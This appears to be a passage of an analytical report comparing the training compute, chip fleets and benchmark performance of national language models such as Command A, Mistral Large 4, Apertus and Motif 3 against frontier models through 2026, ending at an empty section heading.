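Cohere, founded in Toronto, builds language models that businesses and governments can run on their own machines. Its largest model by total parameters, Command A+, was released in May 2026 and has 218 billion parameters, 25 billion of them active. Cohere describes Command A+ as its first mixture-of-experts model, so all 111 billion parameters listed in the documentation for the older Command A must be active.

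Training Command A took 6.7e23 FLOP per trillion tokens, while Command A+ took only 1.5e23. Command A, the older model, therefore probably used more training compute in total, unless Cohere trained Command A+ on more than four times as many tokens.

Cohere does not seem to have published a token count for either model. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for Command A+* (2026) gives the amount of text only as a wide range. If Cohere trained Command A on 5 to 15 trillion tokens, the run took between 3.3e24 and 1.0e25 FLOP. Command A+ would have taken 1.5e24 to 3.0e24 FLOP on 10 to 20 trillion tokens. These estimates are based on the models' sizes and plausible token counts, and they are much less certain than the figure for Apertus.

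The Canadian government committed in October 2026 to invest up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026). That is about US$1.14 billion, roughly the five-year budget of the whole IndiaAI Mission, for a single company. The government will pay in stages and receive shares. In return, Cohere must:

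- stay incorporated and headquartered in Canada
- create at least 1,000 technical jobs there by 2030
- commit at least C$1.7 billion to additional computing infrastructure in Canada by 2030.

The investment is part of a funding round that aims to raise C$7 billion. Dina (2026), in *'Frontier fatalism'*, reports that the round would value Cohere at C$35.7 billion and that the companies of the German retailer Schwarz Group are leading it. At that valuation, the Canadian state would own at most about 4.5 percent. The conditions on its money would give it some influence, but not control. Cohere would not say how much investors had already committed, though its chief financial officer said the first part of the round included most of the target.

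The infrastructure commitment could make much larger training runs possible. Mistral borrowed $60,000 per chip for its Blackwell order. At that rate, C$1.7 billion would buy about 20,000 chips, five times as many as Mistral used for Large 4. Cohere will also need computing power to serve its customers, so it may never use them all in one run.

Cohere is also merging with Aleph Alpha, Germany's best-known private model developer, whose 2023 funding round the German government supported. Cohere announced the plan in April 2026 and a binding agreement on 16 September, subject to regulatory approval. The combined company would use the Cohere name, have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, and employ more than 1,000 people. Cohere must remain incorporated in Canada, so its models would still count as Canadian if that depends on who controls the company.

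### European public models

European public projects have mostly trained smaller models than Apertus. In late 2024, Chavez listed national efforts in Spain, the Netherlands, Sweden and Italy, most of which relied on public supercomputers. The Dutch project, GPT-NL, had a budget of about $15 million. Neither its model nor Spain's planned family of models had been released by then.

Spain released its flagship model, ALIA-40B, in 2025. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center trained it from scratch on about 9 trillion tokens, which comes to roughly 2e24 FLOP, similar to Japan's largest run. A German consortium released Teuken-7B, trained on about 4 trillion tokens, in November 2024.

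In the EuroLLM project, universities and companies from several countries train models that cover all the EU's official languages. The project released a 9-billion-parameter model in 2024 and a 22-billion-parameter model later, each trained on about 4 trillion tokens. A separate, larger consortium, OpenEuroLLM, began work in 2025 on another family of open models for European languages.

| Model | Country | Parameters, total / active | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
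|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metabrain | Saudi Arabia | 250 billion / unknown | 1.1e25, possibly far less | Epoch AI, from parameters and dataset size |
| Apertus 70B | Switzerland | 70 billion / all | 6.7e24 | Developers' own total |
| Command A | Canada | 111 billion / all | 3.3e24 to 1.0e25 | Calculated, assuming 5 to 15 trillion tokens |
| Command A+ | Canada | 218 billion / 25 billion | 1.5e24 to 3.0e24 | Calculated, assuming 10 to 20 trillion tokens |
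| ALIA-40B | Spain | 40 billion / all | about 2e24 | Calculated from parameters and tokens |
| EuroLLM-22B | Several | 22 billion / all | about 5e23 | Calculated from parameters and tokens |
| Teuken-7B | Germany | 7 billion / all | about 2e23 | Calculated from parameters and tokens |

### Why shared EU supercomputers rarely host one long run

The EU and participating countries buy supercomputers through a joint body called EuroHPC and divide the computing time broadly according to how much each side paid. Researchers and companies apply for time through competitive calls, and the winners receive a fixed number of hours to use within a set period, often a year.

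MareNostrum 5 in Barcelona, which was used to train ALIA-40B and the EuroLLM models, shows how sharing a supercomputer limits model size. It has about 4,500 H100 chips. At 24 to 40 percent utilisation, they could perform between 5.5e24 and 9.2e24 operations in 60 days, enough to train a model on the scale of Apertus. But that project would need the whole GPU section for two months, while applicants from Spain, the EU and other partner countries also need time on it.

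A fixed allocation also makes it risky to plan a large model. Developers have to choose a size that fits the hours they have won, and they cannot count on winning more if the run breaks down or takes longer than expected. Training several smaller models is safer, even if the hours would allow one bigger run.

The Apertus team had it easier because CSCS, which operates Alps, was a partner in the project. CSCS could move servers, extend time limits and repair the system to suit a single deadline. A consortium that wins time on another organisation's supercomputer usually has to follow the operator's rules. The EU's planned AI gigafactories would provide much more computing power, but a single long run would still depend on someone giving that project priority over others.

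## How far below the frontier are these runs?

Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025, used the most training compute of any model for which Epoch AI has published an estimate. Mistral Large 4 used about a fortieth as much, and SK Telecom's A.X K2 about a three-hundredth. The gap was much smaller in 2024, when Mistral Large 2 used about 40 percent as much compute as the largest model released by then.

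### How large is the frontier?

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours to train, based on what it knew about the previous model, Grok 3, and on assumptions about how far xAI had scaled up. It warns that xAI's public statements were often vague. Epoch's estimated total of about 5e26 FLOP implies that the chips averaged 57 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, more than the typical 30 to 50 percent. xAI may have done some of the arithmetic in a faster 8-bit format. At 40 percent of the 16-bit peak, the same chip-hours would have produced 3.5e26 FLOP.

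Estimates of Grok 3's training compute vary by about as much. Epoch AI puts it at 4.6e26 FLOP and places that estimate in its most reliable class. *Slowdown After 2028* suggests about 3e26 from 100,000 H100s, or twice that if xAI trained in 8-bit precision. A range of 3e26 to 6e26 is therefore reasonable for the largest runs of 2025.

The training compute of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, is harder to estimate. Epoch AI's list gives a low-precision figure of 6.4e25 FLOP. In a later analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI said it had better evidence about the chips and the length of the run, and estimated 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days. At 40 percent utilisation, those ranges give 1.2e26 to 5.6e26 FLOP, so the listed figure is probably too low by at least a factor of two.

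The gap is even harder to estimate for the 2026 models because the leading companies do not publish their training compute. *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026) called on them to publish it. OpenAI and Anthropic have instead published how their models' pretraining loss has fallen over time, as Anthropic's chief science officer describes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before post-training. Its fall shows that the models have improved, but not how much compute the improvement took.

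Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took no more than 1e26 FLOP to train, including post-training, and that many took considerably less, according to a passage quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Vladimir Nesov, who publishes his own estimates of frontier runs, replied that Anthropic's largest models could well have exceeded 1e26 FLOP. He guessed about 3e26 FLOP for one of them, Fable 5.0.

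The highest training compute reported for a released model is for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The New York Times put it at nearly an octillion (1e27) calculations, according to *AI: AI Loops 101 (Part 3)* (Parekh, 2026). In 2025, Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that he did not expect a pretraining run of that size until 2027, so OpenAI may have reached it slightly early. But the newspaper's total could include post-training, which You's forecast did not.

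Even 1e27 FLOP is below the long-run trend. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. If the record had kept growing at that rate after Grok 4, it would have reached about 3.7e27 FLOP by October 2026.

A run of that size may be under way. In a stock-market filing quoted by Willison (2026), SpaceX, which now owns xAI, said it was training Grok 5 at its Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis. By August 2026 the site had the computing power of about 1.1 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. At 40 percent utilisation, the whole site could perform 3.4e27 operations in 90 days. But SpaceX shares it with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor, so Grok 5 probably has only part of it.

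The largest training run for any model released by early December 2026 therefore probably took between 5e26 and 1e27 FLOP. The ratios by country below use Grok 4's 5e26 because Epoch AI has explained how it reached that figure. If the GPT-6 Astra figure is right, every national run is twice as far from the frontier as those ratios suggest.

### Why some leading models used less compute

The largest run does not always produce the best model. GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Each earlier numbered generation of GPT had used about 100 times as much compute as the one before.

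The main reason was a change in post-training. Until 2024, developers typically used about a hundred times as much computation for pretraining as for post-training. Then they learned to train models to reason at length before answering, which Epoch AI estimates could deliver the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In its example, a developer that had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could match the result with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training.

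OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. That would have required more experiments and more training tasks, and large models make each experiment slower and more expensive. Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at programming, so OpenAI had little time. It chose a smaller model and did as much post-training as it could.

OpenAI was also short of chips. By You's estimate, it had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and a run of 1e27 FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 of them, probably more, for months. He thought it would have been irresponsible to commit that many to one run, because OpenAI also needed chips to serve its users and test new methods.

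Most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, even though the compute used in the largest runs was growing fivefold a year. Epoch AI expected this to be temporary because developers were increasing post-training compute so quickly that it would soon make up a large part of the total. Increasing it further would then take as much compute as a larger pretraining run. The reported size of GPT-6 Astra fits that forecast, but Anthropic's limit of 1e26 FLOP for most of its models suggests that smaller runs remained competitive in 2026.

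These runs are therefore much closer to a typical leading model than to the largest run. Mistral Large 4 took about an eighth of Anthropic's limit, the Emirati K2-V2 about a sixteenth and A.X K2 about a sixtieth. They would be closer still to the Claude models that took "considerably less" than the limit.

### The largest run in each country

| Country | Largest run | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Quality of estimate | Ratio to Grok 4 |
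|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | 2.1e25 | Fair: cluster details and test scores | 1/24 |
| France, newest | Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | 1.2e25 | Fair: chips and a reported duration | 1/42 |
| Saudi Arabia | Metabrain | March 2024 | 1.1e25 or far less | Poor: doubtful token and parameter counts | 1/45 at most |
| Switzerland | Apertus 70B | September 2025 | 6.7e24 | Good: developers' own total | 1/75 |
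| UAE | K2-V2 | December 2025 | 6.3e24 | Good: developer's counts | 1/80 |
| Canada | Command A | 2025 | 3.3e24 to 1.0e25 | Poor: assumed token count | 1/150 to 1/50 |
| Japan | LLM-jp-4 33B | August 2026 | 2.3e24 | Good: developer's counts | 1/220 |
| South Korea | A.X K1 | Early 2026 | 2.0e24 | Good: developer's counts | 1/250 |
| Spain | ALIA-40B | 2025 | About 2e24 | Good: developer's counts | 1/250 |
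| India | Sarvam 105B | February 2026 | 7.4e23 | Good: developer's counts | 1/680 |
| United Kingdom | None documented | | | | |

Grok 4's training compute is the least certain number used in most of these ratios. If it took 3.5e26 FLOP, every run in the table is 1.4 times closer to it. The order of the countries would stay the same, because the same error applies to all of them. South Korea could move up a few places if LG AI Research disclosed how much text it used to train K-EXAONE 2.0.

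In mid-2025, Mistral was behind a few American companies in training compute by about as much as Chinese developers were. The four Chinese models in Epoch AI's list of large runs from that time took between 1.1e25 and 3.6e25 FLOP, about the same range as Mistral's two flagships of 2024. The only models on the list with estimates above 1e26 FLOP were American. These were Grok 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, the latter with a speculative estimate of 1.5e26.

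### The gap was narrowest in 2024

A fairer test of how each country was doing is to compare its run with the largest model released by the same date.

| National run | Released | Largest model released by then | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B (UAE) | September 2023 | GPT-4, 2.1e25 | 1/6 |
| Mistral Large (France) | February 2024 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 5.0e25 | 1/4.5 |
| Mistral Large 2 (France) | July 2024 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 5.0e25 | 1/2.4 |
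| LLM-jp-3 172B (Japan) | December 2024 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 5.0e25 | 1/23 |
| Apertus 70B (Switzerland) | September 2025 | Grok 4, 5e26 | 1/75 |
| K2-V2 (UAE) | December 2025 | Grok 4, 5e26 | 1/80 |
| LLM-jp-4 33B (Japan) | August 2026 | Grok 4, 5e26 | 1/220 |
| Mistral Large 4 (France) | October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, about 1e27 | 1/83 |

Mistral Large 2 came closest to the frontier, with 1/2.4 of the training compute of Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Seven months later xAI released Grok 3, which took about nine times as much compute as Gemini 1.0 Ultra, so the same Mistral run was now at 1/22 of the frontier. Most of the widening of the gap came from that release. National runs did not catch up afterwards. The UAE's largest run grew by about two-thirds between 2023 and 2025, and Japan's hardly grew at all between 2024 and 2026.

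The gap shows little sign of having widened further for the countries nearest the frontier. Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, took between 1/81 and 1/135 as much compute as Grok 4. Mistral Large 4 took 1/83 as much as GPT-6 Astra and 1/42 as much as Grok 4, which is the better comparison if the Astra figure is wrong.

#### Could estimation error overturn this?

The estimates for Mistral Large 2 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra both rely partly on test scores, a method with an average error of a factor of 2.2. If Epoch AI overestimated Mistral's run by that factor and underestimated Google's by the same amount, the ratio in July 2024 would have been about 1/12 instead of 1/2.4, still well above the 1/42 or 1/83 for Large 4.

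For 2026 to match even that pessimistic figure, Large 4 would have to have used 2.5e25 FLOP, the top of its plausible range, and the largest released run only 3e26. This would require four estimates all to be wrong in the direction that favours 2026, and the published figure for GPT-6 Astra to be more than three times too high.

Falcon 180B allows a check on how the gap has changed without relying on Mistral or on test scores. Its developers disclosed its size, and Transformer cites leaked data that GPT-4 used about 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. Running at full theoretical speed for 100 days, those chips would have performed 6.7e25 operations, about three times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Even if GPT-4 had used that much compute, Falcon 180B would have used 1/18 as much. The gap was therefore almost certainly smaller in 2023 and 2024 than in 2026, though it is unclear whether it grew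 tenfold or thirtyfold.

Comparing models by release date slightly understates the gap in 2024. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's GPT-4.5 training run probably began in May and ended in September of that year, so it would have been under way when Mistral released Large 2. Mistral trained Large 2 with between a twenty-seventh and a sixth of the computation that OpenAI eventually used for that run. Release dates also understate the gap in 2026, however, because xAI was training its Grok 5 model months before Mistral Large 4 came out.

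### How many years behind?

One way to convert a ratio into years is to calculate how long the frontier takes to grow by that much. If the frontier grows fivefold a year, a 42-fold increase takes 2.3 years. The other way is to find when the largest run first exceeded the national run's size and count the years from then until the national model's release.

| National run | Growth needed to reach Grok 4, at fivefold a year | Frontier first passed the same size | Years from then to release |
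|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | 2.3 years | GPT-4, March 2023 | 3.6 |
| K2-V2 | 2.7 years | GPT-4, March 2023 | 2.7 |
| LLM-jp-4 33B | 3.3 years | PaLM, April 2022 | 4.4 |
| A.X K2 | 3.5 years | PaLM, April 2022 | 4.3 |
| Sarvam 105B | 4.0 years | Megatron-Turing NLG, October 2021 | 4.3 |

Google trained the 540-billion-parameter PaLM on 780 billion tokens, which comes to 2.5e24 FLOP. Microsoft and Nvidia trained the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG on 270 billion tokens, which comes to 8.6e23 FLOP.

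The two answers for Mistral Large 4 differ by more than a year, mainly because the growth calculation counts back from Grok 4's release in July 2025, 15 months before Large 4 came out. Adding those months to the calculation's 2.3 years gives about 3.6 years, the same as the answer from historical dates. Measuring against GPT-6 Astra instead gives 2.7 years, because Astra's reported size is only twice Grok 4's, while the fivefold trend would have produced a much larger increase over the same period.

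The frontier also moves in jumps. It went from 2.5e24 FLOP with PaLM to 2.1e25 with GPT-4, so any run between those sizes gets the same historical date. K2-V2 used half as much compute as Mistral Large 4, but its lag looks almost a year shorter on historical dates because MBZUAI released it ten months earlier. The growth calculation avoids this problem, but its result depends on the assumed growth rate. Large 4 is 2.7 years behind Grok 4 at fourfold growth a year and 2.1 years behind at sixfold.

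Historical dates are the better guide to how long ago an American company could have matched a given training run, because they depend less on uncertain figures for 2026 and are easy to interpret. France trained a model in 2026 with somewhat less computation than OpenAI used for GPT-4, which *Slowdown After 2028* dates to 2022. Neither calculation predicts how long catching up would take, which depends on how fast both sides grow from now on.

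### Comparing whole fleets

A developer's available chips indicate what it could train next and how many experiments it can run before committing to a large model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the fleets of five American developers at the end of 2025, including rented chips and chips used to serve customers. The other fleets in the table are calculated from chip counts and 16-bit speeds.

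| Fleet | Date | H100-equivalents | Ratio to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | End of 2025 | 1,743,000 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | End of 2025 | 1,583,000 | 1/1.1 |
| Anthropic | End of 2025 | 1,190,000 | 1/1.5 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | End of 2025 | 996,000 | 1/1.8 |
| SpaceXAI, which makes Grok | End of 2025 | 615,000 | 1/2.8 |
| Mistral's order of 13,800 GB300s | 2026 | 35,000 | 1/50 |
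| Alps, Switzerland | 2025 | 10,800 | 1/160 |
| South Korea's competition, all teams | Second half of 2026 | 6,800 | 1/260 |
| Isambard-AI, United Kingdom | 2025 | 5,400 | 1/320 |
| MBZUAI's cluster for K2-V2 | 2025 | 3,200 | 1/540 |

Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for OpenAI runs from 1.25 million to 2.19 million, which puts Mistral's order between 1/63 and 1/36 of OpenAI's fleet. The interval for Google DeepMind is wider, from 1.0 million to 2.5 million, because Google does not say how it divides its chips between DeepMind and the rest of the company. The national figures cover single clusters or orders, so they may understate each country's or company's total.

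OpenAI had about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, already three times Mistral's order, and its fleet roughly quadrupled in each of the next two years. Comparing Mistral's order with OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 understates the gap, because Mistral was installing its chips during 2026. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. If its fleet also tripled, Mistral's order would be about 1/150 of it by the end of the year.

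A developer with fewer chips can compensate by training for longer, up to a point. OpenAI's entire 2025 fleet could match Grok 4's 246 million H100-hours in six days. Mistral's 13,800 chips would need nearly ten months at the same high utilisation, or about fourteen months at 40 percent, with none of them serving customers. Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, because a developer that waited for better chips and methods could start later and finish with a better model. Frontier runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year and might reach that limit around 2027. Even if Mistral had trained Large 4 for nine months instead of two, it would have used about 5.4e25 FLOP, a ninth of Grok 4's total.

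The difference in fleets matters most for experiments. OpenAI split its computing in 2025 about equally between serving users and research and development, and most of its research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final runs. In December 2025, the world's largest data centre could complete more than 20 runs the size of GPT-4 in a month, according to *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025). Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 and Mistral Large 2, France's largest known run, each took 2.1e25 FLOP to train. An American company with such a site could therefore test an idea at that scale and still have most of the month's computing left.

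Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's operational AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five American fleets together probably accounted for less than half. On those figures, Mistral's order would be 0.2 to 0.3 percent of the world total. Much of the remaining computing power serves other businesses, and a government or national champion that wanted a larger run would have to outbid them for it.

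## Does less training compute mean a weaker model?

The best national models are weaker than the leading closed models (those with private parameters), but the gap is much smaller than their training compute suggests. Mistral Large 4 and South Korea's Motif 3 used about as much compute as the largest training runs of roughly four years earlier, but their abilities are probably closer to those of the best closed models of about one year earlier.

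### A hundredth of the compute

The clearest evidence comes from Chinese models, because Epoch AI publishes estimates of their training compute and their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Grok 4 scored 147.1 with an estimated 5e26 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3.2, released five months later, scored 146.6 with 4.2e24 FLOP, about a 120th as much. Training compute at the frontier usually grows fivefold a year, so an increase of that size would take about three years.

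Grok 4 scored unusually low for the compute it used, so the comparison favors DeepSeek. OpenAI's GPT-5, released a month after Grok 4, scored 150.0 with about an eighth as much compute, though that compute estimate is speculative. A fairer measure of a model's lag is the time since a closed model first reached a similar score.

| Chinese open-weight model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI | Earlier closed model at that level | Lag in months |
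|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2e24 | 146.6 | o3, April 2025 | 8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8e24 | 148.4 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | No estimate | 151.4 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 9.7e24 | 149.7 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 9 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | No estimate | 152.7 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 7 |

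The lags are approximate because the scores are uncertain. Epoch AI's interval for GLM-5.2, for example, runs from 149.0 to 159.7. OpenAI's best score rose by about 14 points between April 2025 and April 2026, so a three-point error would change a lag by two or three months.

Several national developers have had enough compute for the final training run of a model like DeepSeek-V3.2, though perhaps not for the experiments behind it. Switzerland's Apertus and the Emirati K2-V2 each used about one and a half times as much compute as that run. How a developer trains therefore seems to matter more at this scale than moderate differences in compute. Among the three South Korean models with known token counts, the more compute a model used, the lower it scored on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. A.X K2 used the most and scored 35, while Motif 3 used the least and scored 47.

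### Placing Motif 3 and Mistral Large 4

Epoch AI's data end in June 2026, before either model came out, so any estimate of how many months the two models lag has to rely on comparisons with models that have an ECI score.

The best comparison for Motif 3 is GLM-5.1, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in April 2026. The technical report *Motif 3* gives full-test results for both models on 15 measures, and Motif 3 was ahead on ten. GLM-5.1 has an ECI score of 150.7. If Motif 3 is about equally capable, closed models reached its level between August and November 2025, eight to eleven months before its release. This estimate depends partly on Motif's own testing of its model.

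Results on the Artificial Analysis index are similar. Motif 3 scored 47 points on version 4.1.1 of the index in August 2026, according to Edaily. That month Willison (2026) reported 53 points for both GLM-5.2 and an updated DeepSeek V4 Pro, probably on the same version. Motif 3 trailed these two Chinese models by six points, but its training took only about a tenth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Willison also reported 52 points for Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, which has less than a tenth of Motif 3's total parameters.

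Edaily reports that Artificial Analysis judged South Korea a clear third behind the United States and China. Upstage's newer Solar Pro 4 was the second-best South Korean model, with 42 points.

Mistral Large 4 scores only 26.0, but that score is from version 5.0 of the index, which uses different tests. Raschka (2026), who keeps a gallery of open models, therefore warns against comparing scores across versions. By his calculation, Large 4 scored 40.6 in office work, 31.7 in general knowledge, 18.9 in coding and 13.0 in science. The tests are mostly in English, so a national model's ability in its own language adds little to its score.

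Large 4 roughly ties with GLM-5.3 on coding but ranks behind several Chinese models overall. If it is about as capable as the older GLM-5.2, it was eleven months behind the closed models when it came out in October. This guess is rougher than the estimate for Motif 3.

By late November the leading closed models had moved further ahead. Artificial Analysis also scores models by professional field, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the top score in four of the six fields. It beat Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro by 67 to 58 in strategy and operations and by 73 to 51 in engineering.

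### How good is Mistral Large 4 at coding?

Mistral calls Large 4 the best open-weight model for coding. The published results support this, but most of its leads are tiny.

| Test | Who measured it | Large 4 | Closest open-weight rival shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1, long programming tasks | Mistral, for the preview | 62% | GLM-5.3, 61% |
| FrontierCode 2.0, changes good enough to merge | Cognition | 19.7% | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 19.3% |
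| Terminal-Bench 4.0, work at a command line | Artificial Analysis | 41% | GLM-5.3, 40% |
| Coding Agent Index, several tests combined | Artificial Analysis | 48% | GLM-5.3, about equal |

Large 4 has a clearer advantage in efficiency. It used 47 percent fewer tokens per task than GLM-5.3 on the Coding Agent Index, which makes it cheaper to run for the same result.

A one-point lead can disappear when the test setup changes. In a coding test, the model works through a harness, a program that lets it run commands and returns the results. A better harness can raise a model's score. Franzen (2026) traced the DeepSWE scores in Mistral's chart to several sources. Three scores matched figures from Reflection AI, an American developer, while DeepSeek's matched a test that used OpenAI's Codex harness. The benchmark's own leaderboard uses each model's best published configuration, and Franzen found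 that its results differed from those in Mistral's chart.

Raschka's figures show how large the effect can be. His coding score weights FrontierCode at 60 percent and Terminal-Bench at 40 percent. Mistral's published results for those tests would give Large 4 a score of 28.2, but Raschka, who uses Artificial Analysis's results for the main index, gives it 18.9. The gap is most likely due to a different harness. Either number may be a fair measurement, but anyone who compares a 28.2 measured one way with another model's 18.9 measured the other way will get the ranking wrong.

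Three extra weeks of reinforcement learning apparently raised Mistral's Terminal-Bench score by 13 points, although the earlier version's score is Mistral's own measurement. On the overall index, Artificial Analysis' *Mistral* gives the preview 25 points and the final model only 26. Terminal-Bench counts for a tenth of the index, so the gain on that test alone could account for the extra point.

In Surge's blind comparisons of code, human judges preferred Large 4's answers 64 percent of the time over those of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, and 56 percent of the time over those of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. They preferred Large 4 to Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 5.5 only 22 percent of the time.

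### The argument that a strong open model is cheap

Kan and colleagues argued in September 2026 that training a nearly leading open model takes fewer resources than most people think. Their main evidence was that Motif 3 beat the two best American open models of the time, Thinking Machines' Inkling and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Motif had 768 B200 GPUs, $17 million from investors and fewer than 30 staff, while Thinking Machines had raised $2 billion in its first funding round. They credit Motif's result to focus and conclude that every major country could afford a similar run.

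They also concede that open models are not the core business of either American company. Motif 3 therefore showed that a small team could beat rivals with other priorities, which is less impressive than catching up with the Chinese developers or the closed models. The team also had more experience than its size suggests, because Motif was a spin-off from Moreh, which makes software for AI computing.

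A more serious weakness is that Motif was the best of several attempts. The other three South Korean teams in the second round had similar state support and scored between 31 and 37. A government that paid for a single run of this size should probably expect a result closer to theirs. The example therefore shows only that 1e24 FLOP can be enough for a strong open model.

### What makes a small run go further

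The largest reduction in training compute comes from sparser models, which use a smaller share of their parameters for each token. Motif 3 uses 4 percent of its 314 billion parameters. Training a model that used all of them on the same text would have taken 2.4e25 FLOP, about 24 times as much, though the model would have been better.

Sparse models are harder to train. If the router favours a few experts early on, those experts learn faster, which makes the router choose them even more often. The others learn very little and contribute little to the model. Motif countered this by adding random noise to the router's early choices so that more experts were trained. When a layer's router still chose only a few experts, Motif's engineers replaced it with a copy of the router from a neighbouring layer that didn't have the problem.

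Data selection also helps. SK Telecom trained A.X K2 on only about half of the text it had collected, and it changed the mixture as training went on. Ordinary web pages fell from 70 percent of the planned mixture in the first stage to 26 percent in the second and about 10 percent in the last. Examples of instructions, step-by-step reasoning and software tool use replaced them. The most useful and difficult text therefore came late in training, when the model could already process language well.

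Published methods save a developer from paying for its own experiments. SK Telecom used other researchers' scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's size and settings to its results, to choose A.X K2's design, learning rate and batch size. Many of its other methods came from Chinese companies:

- a compact way to store what the model has already read, from DeepSeek
- a method that lets the model look back at only the most relevant 2,048 tokens of a long text, also from DeepSeek
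- the reinforcement-learning algorithm, from MiniMax.

Motif started from the same storage method and improved it. In a trial with a model of about 10 billion parameters, its version reached a given prediction error with 9 percent fewer training tokens.

Finally, developers can train on text that stronger models have written. A model can learn more from a clear worked solution than from a typical web page, and a strong model can write millions of such solutions. The smaller model's total does not include the compute used to train the stronger model. The 1.7e24 FLOP for A.X K2 therefore correctly measures SK Telecom's run, but it leaves out some of the computation that made the model good.

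### How independent is A.X K2?

SK Telecom trained all of A.X K2's parameters itself and has published them, so no foreign company can take the model away. But much of the training data came from abroad. English web pages supplied about 3.9 trillion of the 8.2 trillion pretraining tokens, and the largest source of those pages was Nvidia's Nemotron-CC collection. SK Telecom's own collection of Korean web pages supplied about 1.2 trillion tokens. Most of the programming code also came from an Nvidia collection.

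SK Telecom generated synthetic text with stronger open models as well as its own. During reinforcement learning, a strong external model wrote reference answers, which a judge model used to score A.X K2's attempts.

Motif relied on Nvidia even more. About 70 percent of its pretraining text and most of its worked examples for post-training came from Nvidia's Nemotron collections. Motif also built its reinforcement learning on Nvidia's software and used Nvidia's collection of automatically graded tasks.

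If Nvidia withdrew its datasets, both companies would still have their copies. Training their next models would be harder, because those will need more recent text and probably better synthetic data from stronger models.

Training on foreign models' answers also weakens the cultural case for a national model, because the new model can pick up errors and assumptions that outsiders may find hard to trace. A.X K2's planned training mixture went from 73 percent English and 15 percent Korean in the first stage to 90 percent English and 6 percent Korean in the last.

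The advantage in Korean was correspondingly small. A.X K2 scored 80.5 percent on a test based on Korean professional exams, compared with 78.8 for DeepSeek-V4 Flash, a Chinese model. On a test of Korean linguistics, DeepSeek-V4 Flash led 75.3 to 73.0. The case for A.X K2 therefore depends more on the ability to train and control a model than on better performance in Korean.

### Do the scores overstate these models?

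A developer can tune a model to the tests used to rank it, which would make a small training run look better than it is. Kan and colleagues accept that Motif might have done this to some extent, but they argue that a gap of ten or more points on the Artificial Analysis index has nearly always reflected a large real difference. When the government eliminated Motif 3, it led the next South Korean model by exactly ten points.

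Their reply is reasonable for comparisons between developers that tune about equally, but it cannot show whether Motif tuned more than the others. Motif 3's result on version 5.0 of the index would be better evidence, because that version was released after the model. Large 4's FrontierCode result is harder to explain by tuning, since Cognition keeps the test private.

An accurate average can still hide large weaknesses. A.X K2 reached the gold-medal score on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and beat every model SK Telecom compared it with on a set of very hard competition problems. But it scored 36 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.1, while six rival open models scored between 51 and 66. SK Telecom attributes the weakness to limited reinforcement learning on such tasks. Motif trained a specialist model on these tasks and reports 75 percent with less pretraining compute than A.X K2,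 so more pretraining was not the only way to improve.

Developers can also change a ranking by choosing which questions to count. SK Telecom removed 87 of the 503 questions from a test of long documents because they contained Chinese characters, although the test was supposed to be in English. The score of its model, A.X K2, rose from 62.2 to 63.9 and its rivals' scores fell slightly, which moved A.X K2 from third place to second. SK Telecom published both results.

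Users and outside experts both ranked Motif 3 last in the South Korean competition, which is the strongest evidence that its benchmark scores overstated its usefulness. Kan and colleagues reply that the user tests were not blind and that nobody has explained what tasks the users tried. These are good reasons to distrust the ranking, but they do not prove that users would have liked Motif 3 in a fair test. Surge's blind comparisons gave Large 4's code a fair test, and the result broadly agreed with the benchmarks.

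### What if others stop publishing?

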